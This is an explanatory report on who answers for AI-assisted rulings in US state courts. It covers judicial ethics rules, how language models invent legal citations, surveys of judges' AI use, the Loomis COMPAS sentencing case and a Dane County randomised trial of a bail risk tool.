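# Judicial responsibility for AI-assisted rulings in US state courts

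## How a state court ruling is made and who answers for it

State courts hear most litigation in the United States, including divorces, evictions, debt claims and the great majority of criminal prosecutions. Judges in these courts and their staff now use generative AI, software that produces new text or other content in reply to a prompt, to research law, summarise filings and draft orders. Some had already worked for years with older software that produces risk scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Judges see these scores before deciding on bail or a sentence. State court systems agree that the judge remains responsible for the ruling, whatever software helped produce it. The same applies to commissioners and magistrates with power to decide cases, whom court rules group with judges as "judicial officers".

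How much that responsibility helps someone who loses because of a bad ruling depends on two things that long predate AI software: how rulings are written and what can happen to the judges who sign them.

### From filing to signature

An ordinary ruling starts when a lawyer, or a person without one, files a motion, which is a written request that the court do something, such as dismiss a claim or change a custody arrangement. A brief usually comes with it, setting out the facts and citing the statutes and earlier decisions that the filer says support the request. The other side files its opposition, and the judge may hold a hearing. Someone then has to check whether the law is as the lawyers describe it. In a well-staffed court, a law clerk or staff attorney reads the filings, looks up the cited cases, searches for others, and writes a memo or a draft ruling. The judge and these helpers, including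 interns, make up the judge's chambers. The judge edits the draft or writes a new one, then signs it, which makes it an order that binds the parties.

Many trial judges have no such help. One judge quoted in the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey of state courts, had lost a clerk to funding problems and was using AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with case law and statutes. An older response to the same shortage is the proposed order, a draft ruling that one side's lawyer writes for the judge to sign, with or without changes. Proposed orders save a lot of time, but one has also led to invented cases appearing in a trial judge's order in Georgia. A judge who requests a proposed order must keep both sides informed. In 2009 the Ohio Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a judge who had asked an assistant prosecutor, without involving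 the defence, to prepare the sentencing order in a death penalty case.

Judges were signing text written by other people long before chatbots existed. In *AI and the Courts*, Lebovits (2026), a New York judge, points out that the people who write first drafts for judges also make mistakes, and that the duty to verify is the same whoever or whatever wrote the draft. Two people normally review a draft from chambers, but the judge may be the only one to review a proposed order if the opposing party has no lawyer or never responds. A judge with a crowded docket may have only minutes to spend on it.

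### What can happen to the ruling, and to the judge

The usual remedy for a wrong ruling is an appeal. The losing party asks a higher court to review the order, and that court can uphold it, reverse it, or vacate and remand, which means cancelling the order and sending the case back for a new decision. An appeal can correct the ruling, but its only effect on the judge is some embarrassment. It also depends heavily on the losing party, who has to notice the error, pay for the appeal and file on time. A party who failed to object in the trial court may have lost the right to raise the point, which lawyers call forfeiture. Appellate courts also let many errors stand if the result would have been the same without them.

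Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana state appeals court judge, told the ABA Journal that courts can sanction a lawyer for a mistake, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law." That is true of an appellate court's published opinion, which lower courts must follow. A trial judge's order binds only the parties, but it can take effect immediately, and a parent who loses custody under a bad order cannot recover the lost time with their child even if an appeal succeeds.

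Complaints about judges themselves go to the state's judicial conduct commission, which investigates them and imposes discipline or recommends it, often to the state's highest court. Discipline can range from a private warning to removal from office. A commission cannot change a ruling, and it will not ordinarily punish a judge for getting one wrong. In most states the grounds for discipline are wilful misconduct, or conduct that damages the administration of justice and brings the office into disrepute. Under the advisory notes to *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. 2* (2015), an error of law or fact is not grounds for discipline on its own. To show incompetence, a complainant needs a pattern of decisions that wilfully or blatantly ignore or misstate settled law, or else evidence of fraud, corrupt motive or bad faith.

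Judges need some protection of this kind, because a judge who could lose the job over a reversal would have a strong reason to rule timidly. But the protection is a poor fit for AI errors. Maine probably would not discipline a judge who signed one order containing an invented case after honestly failing to check it, though it might discipline a judge who did so every month.

Most states put at least some of their judges on the ballot, either against an opponent or in a retention election, where voters decide only whether the judge should stay. Elsewhere a governor, a legislature or a commission may decide on reappointment. Neither voters nor these officials need proof of misconduct, so in principle a careless judge could lose office this way when a disciplinary commission would not act. In practice, terms last for years and few voters follow individual orders. Voters can also punish a judge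 for a correct but unpopular ruling. A legislature can remove a judge in the middle of a term by impeachment, in which one house typically brings charges and the other tries them. Legislatures rarely use impeachment and generally keep it for corruption or serious abuse of office, so they seem very unlikely to impeach a judge over a faulty citation.

Judicial immunity nearly always protects judges from being sued for damages over their judicial acts, even acts that were badly wrong or malicious. The standard example is *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). An Indiana judge had approved a mother's petition to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter, with no hearing and no lawyer for the girl, and the US Supreme Court held him immune. The rationale for the doctrine is that every case has a loser, who can appeal, and that judges would decide cases with their own liability in mind if every loser could sue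 them.

The two main exceptions to judicial immunity are acts that are not judicial, such as firing an employee, and acts in the complete absence of jurisdiction. Signing an order on a motion in a pending case is clearly a judicial act, and using software to write the draft probably doesn't change that. A litigant who spends thousands of dollars getting a fabricated case removed from an order may recover some of that money from the lawyer who cited the case, but not from the judge who signed the order. Immunity from damages does not protect a judge from discipline or criminal charges.

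### The ethics rules that recur

Each state has a code of judicial conduct, the binding ethics rules for its judges, usually based on a model code from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. Ethics bodies publish advisory opinions on what the code allows, and they have had to fit AI into rules written with people in mind. Five rules come up repeatedly. The wording here follows the 2007 text in the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *2007 ABA Model Code vs. Minn. Code of Judicial Conduct*, except for Rule 1.2, which that comparison leaves out.

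Rule 1.2, the broadest, requires judges to act in a way that promotes public confidence in the judiciary. It falls under a canon that requires judges to avoid "impropriety and the appearance of impropriety", in the wording of the Wyoming Commission on Judicial Conduct and Ethics. A legally correct ruling could therefore still raise a problem under Rule 1.2 if the way the judge reached it looked improper enough.

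Rule 2.5 requires judges to be competent, which means having the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for their work. In the Indiana courts' *Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct* (1993), the comment to this rule also covers the benefits and risks of technology relevant to the job. Other states' rules may already cover technology without being amended. The National Center for State Courts' *Guidance for Use of AI and Generative AI in Courts* (2024), which a team of state chief justices and court administrators produced with the center's support, says the model rule may include a duty to keep up with technology.

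Rule 2.7 requires a judge to hear and decide assigned matters unless disqualified. Its comment concerns judges who step aside to avoid difficult or unpopular cases, which is a different problem from judges handing decisions to a machine. Rule 2.9 addresses that problem more plainly by letting a judge consult court staff and other judges, provided the judge "does not abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter".

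AI fits worst with the rest of Rule 2.9, whose main purpose is to stop judges from hearing about a case from one side, or from any outsider, without the parties present. A judge may get written advice from a disinterested expert on the law, but only after telling the parties who the expert is and what the question is, and giving them a chance to object and respond. A judge may not investigate the facts independently, and the comment extends that ban to electronic sources. A judge can consult a chatbot without telling anyone if it counts as something like staff, but the parties should have notice if it is more like an outside expert. If its output includes a fact about the case that is not in the record, the judge should not consider that fact at all. The National Center for State Courts says only that AI output could "arguably" count as improper outside information in some circumstances.

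Under Rule 2.12, which covers supervision, judges must require their staff, and anyone else under their direction and control, to act consistently with the judge's own obligations. Judges are also responsible for what those people do at their direction. A clerk who uses AI software is plainly staff, whether or not the software itself could be, so a judge who has never used a chatbot can still be responsible under the rule for how a clerk uses one.

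### What the software does, and how it invents a case

Judges use AI roughly for search, summary, drafting and prediction. Search tools from the big legal publishers take a question in ordinary language, look for relevant passages in a database of real decisions, and write an answer with links. Summary tools condense the case file. Schlegel told the ABA Journal that he uses AI to search long case records and summarise testimony, and that the results cite the record directly. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses it to build timelines. Drafting ranges from fixing grammar to writing the first version of an order. Schlegel accepts AI for proofreading and editing, but not for decision-making.

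Risk scores are predictive, and they fail in a different way. A typical score shows how often past defendants with similar records and circumstances reoffended or failed to appear. It cites no cases, so its errors can't be caught by looking for invented citations. A score that is badly calibrated or unfair to some group looks the same on the page as a sound one.

Language models can fabricate citations, referring to cases, statutes or quotations that do not exist, because of the way they generate text. A model builds its answer piece by piece, at each step choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It has learned from many legal documents what a citation looks like: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of reports, a page and a year. When a user asks for authority on some point, the model is likely to produce text in that form, and it can fill in each part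 plausibly whether or not the whole corresponds to a real case. The tool does not look the case up unless its makers have added a step to do so. Lebovits cites a 2024 study of public models that found false legal content in at least 58% of responses. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current tools, but courts are still vacating orders over fictitious authority.

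Connecting the model to a real legal database removes much of this problem. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* that specialised legal tools can reduce the risk of fake cases, but that other errors, such as misdescribing what a case held, are harder to eliminate. The result can be a misattributed citation, which cites a real case for a point that the case does not support. A clerk can catch a fabricated case in seconds because it won't appear in the database, but a misattributed case will appear there, so somebody has to read it to find the error.

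Either kind of error can come from a lawyer's brief, a proposed order or the judge's chambers. The clearest examples of errors from chambers are federal. The ABA Journal reported that judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had withdrawn rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes. Both judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk in one case and an intern in the other had used generative AI.

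### How many judges use AI

Figures on AI use by state judges are rough. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) drew on a March and April 2025 survey of 443 judges and staff in state, county and municipal courts. Only 17% said their court had generative AI in place. In the 2026 edition, an overwhelming majority of the 116 respondents used AI in their work in some way, mostly public products such as ChatGPT, but just over 10% said their court had built AI tools into its operations. More than 70% said it had not and had no plans to within a year. The drop from 17% is probably not a real decline, since the sample was much smaller and the question was different. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, but they were only some of the 116 respondents, who also included administrators, clerical staff and technology workers.

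If these answers are accurate, much of the AI use in state courts happens on individual initiative, with tools the court did not choose. Only 39% said their court provided any AI training, and 11% said it was both provided and required for their role.

The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in 10 states, held in October and November 2025. All 13 used generative AI, but the researchers had picked them as early adopters, so the interviews give detail about how judges use it but can't show how many do. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the judges found it most useful for administrative work, such as planning legal education events and drafting speeches, though some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work. They all agreed that the judge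 must remain the one who decides.

The most careful survey of judges' AI use covers federal judges, and its results may not carry over to state courts, where staffing, caseloads and rules differ. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues, a team led from Northwestern University, sent the survey to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges, and 112 responded. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Research was the most common use, at 30%. Very few reported using AI for work closer to the ruling itself. About 2% used it to draft documents filed in cases, 4.5% to inform decisions, and 1.8% (two judges) to make decisions.

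With 112 answers, those percentages have a margin of error of around nine points either way, even if the judges who replied were typical. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Fifteen judges also answered inconsistently, saying in one place that they did not use AI in their work and in another that they used particular AI tools, three of them weekly. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may have been unsure what counts as AI.

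The answers about chambers matter more for responsibility. Nearly 40% of the judges reported that other people in their chambers used AI for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because judges may not know, and a few said they did not. About a quarter had no official policy on AI for their staff, while a fifth formally prohibited it. One judge described a clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI version were fake. Another judge did not use AI tools but had a spouse who did and who passed on the research findings. If those findings concerned a pending case, a state judge in the same position would have to explain the communication under Rule 2.9, whether or not it involved AI.

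Three questions are worth asking about every court policy, ethics opinion and appeal on this subject. Who answers for a wrong ruling, and through what process? Whom must the court tell that AI helped prepare the ruling? Who checks the AI's output, and against what, before the judge signs?

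## Wisconsin: sentencing with a risk score in State v. Loomis

State courts faced these questions about risk scores well before anyone used a chatbot to draft an order. The best-known case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which a prisoner argued that his sentencing judge should not have considered a commercial risk score. The justices unanimously upheld the sentence but set conditions on how judges may use such scores. It is hard to see how a defendant could prove that a judge had broken these conditions, though they sound strict.

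### The plea, the score and the sentence

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and two firearms charges. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. Under a plea agreement, he pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", a Wisconsin practice that lets a judge consider dismissed charges when sentencing on the rest. He faced up to seventeen and a half years.

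The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a pre-sentence report, which describes an offender's background. It came with an assessment from COMPAS, a risk tool made by the private company Northpointe. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had adopted COMPAS in 2012 for its own staff. The software uses information from the offender's criminal file and an interview to score pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report also carried the department's warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

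The prosecutor asked Judge Horne to use the scores in sentencing Loomis. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He said he was ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment tools, and Loomis's history, including his record on supervision. He also treated the read-in shooting charges as a serious aggravating factor because he did not believe Loomis's account. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years under supervision.

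Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that a judge reading its bar charts would not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused, saying he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

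### Loomis's objections and the court's answers

Loomis based his appeal on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In Wisconsin this includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and so a right to read the pre-sentence report and dispute it. Loomis could read his scores but not test them, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. He compared his case to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on information the lawyers never saw.

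The court found the comparison imperfect because Horne and Loomis had seen the same report. Northpointe had said the scores depended largely on criminal history, and the report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how often Loomis had been arrested (12 times) and how often he had gone back to custody while on parole (five or more). Loomis could check those answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

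But a defendant can confirm that 12 arrests is the right number and still not know how much they add to the score, or whether they should add that much. Danielle Citron pointed out in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, published on the day of the ruling, that Loomis had notice of the score but did not know how Northpointe produced it.

A secret method can also be judged by how accurate its predictions are, but the evidence before the court was mixed. A New York study had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, but a 2010 study for the same department called it reliable. In the 2010 study, the general reoffending scale scored 0.70, which met the conventional standard on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but the violence scale fell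 short. Journalists had also analysed about 10,000 cases from Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed their analysis. Four years after Wisconsin adopted the tool, nobody had completed a validation study for the state. The justices said they were in no position to evaluate the research, so they never found that COMPAS was accurate and required pre-sentence reports to mention the doubts.

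Loomis also argued that he had a right to a sentence based on his own character and conduct, but that the score described a group. Thompson compared COMPAS to the way car insurers sort drivers by risk, and Northpointe wrote in its own guide for practitioners that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level". As an example of what can go wrong, the Department of Corrections described a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failure on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offence on record. The court answered that a score could still help a judge reach an individual sentence as one piece of information among several. It expected judges to use their discretion with each defendant, much as the department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

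Taken alone, the objection to group data would also rule out predictions that judges make without a risk score. A judge who thinks that a man with 12 arrests will probably offend again is reasoning from what other people have done, but less carefully than a score based on counted cases. Thompson made the more serious complaint that the judge could not tell which group the score came from.

Because the COMPAS formula was a trade secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis thought it might treat being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court held that using gender promoted accuracy, though it did not know how the formula used it. It accepted that men reoffend more often on average and reasoned that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both men and women. It added that Loomis had not shown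 that Horne relied on gender in choosing the sentence. The court did not decide an equal protection claim, the more usual constitutional challenge to different treatment by sex, because Loomis had not brought one.

### The rule and the written cautions

Under *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge may not use a risk score to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The opinion's wording is stricter than the summary in MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), which described a ban on making the score the sole factor in a sentence's severity.

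In practice the rule may be closer to that summary. The court allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set conditions such as drug testing or electronic monitoring, and to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. If a judge decides that supervision would be unsafe, the alternative is usually prison. And if a low score can help keep someone out of prison, an offender with a high score is worse off by comparison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), praised the opinion's detail but expected that a high score would still make it harder to avoid prison or get a minimum sentence.

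Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits in writing, together with five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
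- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and tools like this need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- COMPAS was meant for corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted this list updated as new research appeared but did not assign anyone to do it. *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, a post on a Wisconsin public defenders' blog, says the last caution matches what the tool's developer had told journalists. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published under the vendor's newer name, presented the ruling more favorably, as permission to keep using COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions".

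The cautions tell the judge about the weaknesses of a tool that the corrections department supplies. The department provides them, and the defendant can read them too. This is an unusual form of disclosure, because people who call for courts to disclose AI use generally want judges to tell the parties about tools that chambers has used. A defendant in Wisconsin knows that there is a score and has a list of arguments against it from the state's highest court, but does not know how the company calculated it.

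### Considering a score and relying on it

Two justices wrote separately. One of them, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, thought the majority had used "rely" and "consider" as if they meant the same thing. On Point's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* quotes the lower appeals court's question, which was whether due process stops judges from "relying on" COMPAS. Using dictionary definitions, Roggensack wrote that to rely on something is to depend on it, while to consider it is to observe it and weigh it along with other things. She concluded that a judge may consider COMPAS, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

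This works well enough in easy cases. A judge who sends everyone with a score above seven to prison is relying on the score, while one who looks at it and then gives five other good reasons is not. But in close cases, any factor the judge gives weight to will change the outcome when everything else is evenly balanced. A score that does so was decisive, even though the judge only weighed it. Roggensack did not explain what a judge should do in such a case.

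Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would have also required judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record each time they considered it. She thought that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had not understood the tool. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without comment. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote, though Northpointe might not have revealed much because it treated the tool's workings as a trade secret. She cited a study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues (2014), which found that a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that holds generally, states could switch to a published formula and lose little or no accuracy.

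### Can an appeal court tell whether the score was decisive?

Loomis's lawyer, Michael Rosenberg, argued in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015) that Horne had "materially relied" on COMPAS. Horne had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. But the justices concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". They pointed to the other reasons he gave at sentencing and to his statement, made only after Loomis had challenged the use of COMPAS, that the sentence would have been the same without it.

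Horne may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Loomis had a long record and, Horne believed, had been involved in a shooting. Rosenberg conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. But even an honest judge can be wrong about what influenced a decision, and no judge is neutral about whether their own sentence should stand.

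A Wisconsin defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and usually the only evidence is the transcript. So a judge could let the score determine the sentence and still comply with Loomis on paper, by citing the offence and the defendant's record and adding that the COMPAS score supports the same sentence. An appeal court reviews one case at a time, but finding out whether scores change decisions requires comparing many, as an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, was designed to do.

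The requirement of independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds, because COMPAS derives its scores largely from criminal history, which is among the first things a judge will cite as an independent reason for a sentence. The same arrests can therefore count twice. The Indiana Supreme Court accepted this kind of overlap in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), because sentencing evidence often repeats itself. That is fair if the judge recognises the repetition. Horne said that the score "reinforced" his other findings, which suggests that he treated it more like a second opinion.

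A Wisconsin judge still can't openly base a prison term on a COMPAS score, and an appeals court could vacate a sentence if the judge gave no other reason for it.

### Do the cautions change anything?

*Loomis* is not an encouraging example of a judge heeding warnings about risk scores. Horne sentenced Loomis before the court wrote its five cautions, but he had seen the department's own warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor urged him to use the scores in setting the sentence anyway, and he cited them in ruling out probation. The justices upheld the sentence because he said he would have imposed the same one without the scores.

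The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), called the written advisement an ineffective way to change how judges evaluate scores. One reason to agree is that the cautions don't explain how to use a score. Suppose a black defendant scores eight for violent reoffending. The judge learns that some studies have raised concerns about race, but not whether this eight should be a seven or a four. The judge can ignore the score, accept it or guess at a correction. Slobogin, too, thought the warnings might be hard to follow. And a judge who reads the same paragraph in every report will probably stop noticing it. The cautions may be more useful to defence lawyers, who can quote them in court without hiring a statistician.

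Defenders of risk scores argue that the alternatives are worse. In the state's brief, Schimel and Remington (2016) argued that COMPAS measures risk more accurately than any other method. Justice Brent Appel, who had serious doubts about these tools, made a more cautious version of the argument in his concurrence to the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018). He wrote that sentencing by gut feeling leaves implicit bias unchecked and risks "telling us more about the judge than the person being sentenced". This is a strong point, because a judge's hunch is also a secret method, and nobody has validated it on any population. But it supports using a tested tool, and Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own offenders.

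### Indiana and Iowa

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin rule in force without endorsing it. Other states have set their own rules. By 2016, for example, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider risk assessments.

Indiana's high court had reached a similar rule six years before *Loomis*. Anthony Malenchik, a 20-year-old with a long record, received six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen property as a habitual offender. His judge had mentioned his high scores on a substance-abuse test and on the LSI-R, a widely used survey of offenders' risks and needs. The Indiana Supreme Court held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and cannot set the length of a sentence, but that judges should if possible use scores in deciding how a sentence is served, including whether to suspend it. Unlike Wisconsin's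 justices, the Indiana court called the tools reliable and required no written cautions. Its rule also stops defendants from benefiting directly from a good score. In a companion case, *J.S. v. State* (2010), as summarised by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a man convicted of child molesting had wanted his relatively low score to count as mitigating.

In Iowa the main obstacle for defendants has been forfeiture. Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary, and prosecutors recommended a suspended sentence. The judge instead sent him to prison for up to ten years, after reading a report whose only information about his risk assessment was that he should be supervised "at an intensive level". The state's court of appeals threw out the sentence because no statute authorised using the tool at sentencing. The Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the sentence because Guise had never made that argument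 and had not raised due process before the trial judge. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) reported that the court rejected two other defendants' challenges on similar grounds at the same time. The court therefore left the due process question undecided.

Appel agreed that Guise should have objected, but pointed out that an objection might achieve little. Defendants ordinarily get the report only a few days before sentencing. That is long enough to ask the judge to note the limits described in *Loomis* and *Malenchik*, but not to find an expert. A defendant without money also needs the court's approval to hire one. A defendant in jail who hopes for probation might have to stay there weeks longer to challenge the score.

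Demetrias Martin did object to his risk assessment when he was resentenced for robbery in Iowa. By then, a state statute required judges to consider "a validated risk assessment" when setting the minimum term for that crime. Martin's report rated him as high risk for violent reoffending without explaining why, and his lawyer complained that he could not respond to a bare conclusion. The judge agreed that the basis for the rating was missing, said the rating would get minimal weight, and imposed the same minimum term as before, 70% of a 25-year sentence. In *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024), the Iowa Supreme Court affirmed because Martin had offered no evidence that the assessment was unsound. He had the report for about two months and could have called its author as a witness or asked for more time. The court did not decide what the state must show to prove that an assessment is "validated",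 because Martin had not raised that point at sentencing.

This is somewhat circular, since Martin complained that he lacked the information to challenge the assessment and lost because he did not produce any. The report's author might have been able to tell him which answers went into the rating, but perhaps not how the tool weighed them or whether anyone had tested it in Iowa.

Some defendants want the judge to consider a risk score. Sean Sheets argued that his judge had failed to recognise the discretion to consider a risk assessment, and he won a new sentencing in the Iowa Court of Appeals' *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025). Ryan Allen, convicted of robbing a fast-food restaurant, asked the Iowa Court of Appeals (2023) for a resentencing at which the judge would consider a validated assessment. When he was resentenced, the assessment counted his unemployment before prison against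 him, although he now had a prison job. Allen knew this, whereas Martin's report had not told him any of the facts behind his rating. Allen appealed again, and the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld the sentence.

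## Dane County: an experiment on how a judge uses machine advice

The *Loomis* rule lets judges consider a risk score but not base a prison term on it. This protects defendants only if judges weigh scores critically. They might instead show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One sentencing transcript can't show whether a judge weighed the score or simply accepted it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, could give a better answer, because officials withheld the score in half of the cases.

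The trial began in 2017, the year after *Loomis*, and concerned bail rather than sentencing. Like most research on how judges use risk scores, it came before the research on language models and studied an older kind of tool. Researchers were testing language models on legal tasks by 2024, but few of their experiments involve judges.

### The tool and the hearing

The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers had built from past cases with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. The PSA uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Its factors and weights are public, unlike those of COMPAS. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either a signature bond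 or cash bail. A person released on a signature bond promises to return to court and pays nothing up front. Cash bail requires a deposit before release, so people who can't raise the money may stay in jail.

Judicial officers called commissioners make this decision at a person's first court appearance. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the interim report on the trial, describes hearings of three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 people passing through the courtroom in an afternoon. The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard briefly from a prosecutor and a public defender. Both lawyers usually got the PSA printout only minutes before the session started.

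One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases. The trial therefore covered many arrests but very few judges, and another commissioner might have responded to the printout quite differently.

### Odd and even case numbers

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the commissioner and the lawyers a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them; in odd-numbered cases, they got no printout. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the numbers, so the two groups of arrestees should have differed only by chance. Dane County had also sped up first hearings and was starting to send text reminders of court dates, so a before-and-after comparison would have mixed up the effects of those reforms with the effect of the score.

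Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years. The most detailed published analyses use only the first year of cases. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) counted 1,891 cases from that year, including only the first hearing for anyone arrested more than once. They believed the experiment was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

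Hanson told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he could partly guess the scores it would have given in the odd-numbered cases. If he was right, the trial understates the effect of having the score, because he carried some of what he had learned from the printouts into hearings without one.

### What the commissioners did with the score

The printout appeared to make almost no difference to how often commissioners gave signature bonds. They gave them to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the printout and 705 of the 948 in the group with it.

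The totals were identical, but the printout seems to have pushed some decisions towards cash bail and about as many away from it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, which exists for every case whether or not the commissioner saw it. Commissioners matched the recommendation about 70% of the time without the printout and 75.5% of the time with it.

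Commissioners gave the tool's advice some weight but often departed from it. When the printout recommended cash bail, they still chose a signature bond in 162 of 335 cases (48%), compared with 57% without the printout.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the full trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner had no printout, compared with 45% when the commissioner had one. Most of the others had to pay $500 or less. The researchers call the overall changes modest, which is fair, but the printout seems to have determined whether about one in eight people with that score had to pay to get out of jail.

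Imai and colleagues also found what they call only suggestive evidence in the first-year data that the printout made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, even though the tool does not use gender. They found little effect on racial differences.

Hanson's account of how he used the printout is close to what the *Loomis* court had in mind. He started with the score for missing court and checked the missed dates behind it, then looked for pending cases. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, and doubted that the recommendation rested on good evidence. He liked the tool overall, calling it "the best tool I have," and believed it improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

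### Did the score improve the decisions?

The printouts apparently did not improve outcomes. Danser and colleagues reported that 28% of people in the group with printouts were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended, against 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

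The researchers offer two explanations but are sure of neither. The PSA may have been bad at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Or the kind of bail may have hardly mattered. They estimated that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees, so even a perfect score could not have achieved much by improving decisions about the other 95%.

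A county official's memo announced that starting in January 2020, four years before the final report, staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the first-year data to test whether the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the score, or the score alone made the fewest mistakes. They counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, and demanding cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The second kind cannot be identified in any single case, because once a commissioner demands cash, nobody finds out what the person would have done otherwise.

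Randomisation avoids this problem because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 800 in every 1,000, and that commissioners give signature bonds to 600 of those 800 without the printout and to 620 with it. Then 200 people were needlessly asked for cash without the printout and 180 with it. The researchers don't know the true share, but the difference would still be 20 if it were 700 in every 1,000.

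By this measure, the printout did not significantly change the commissioners' error rate. There was also no sign that it helped them choose the right recommendations to overrule.

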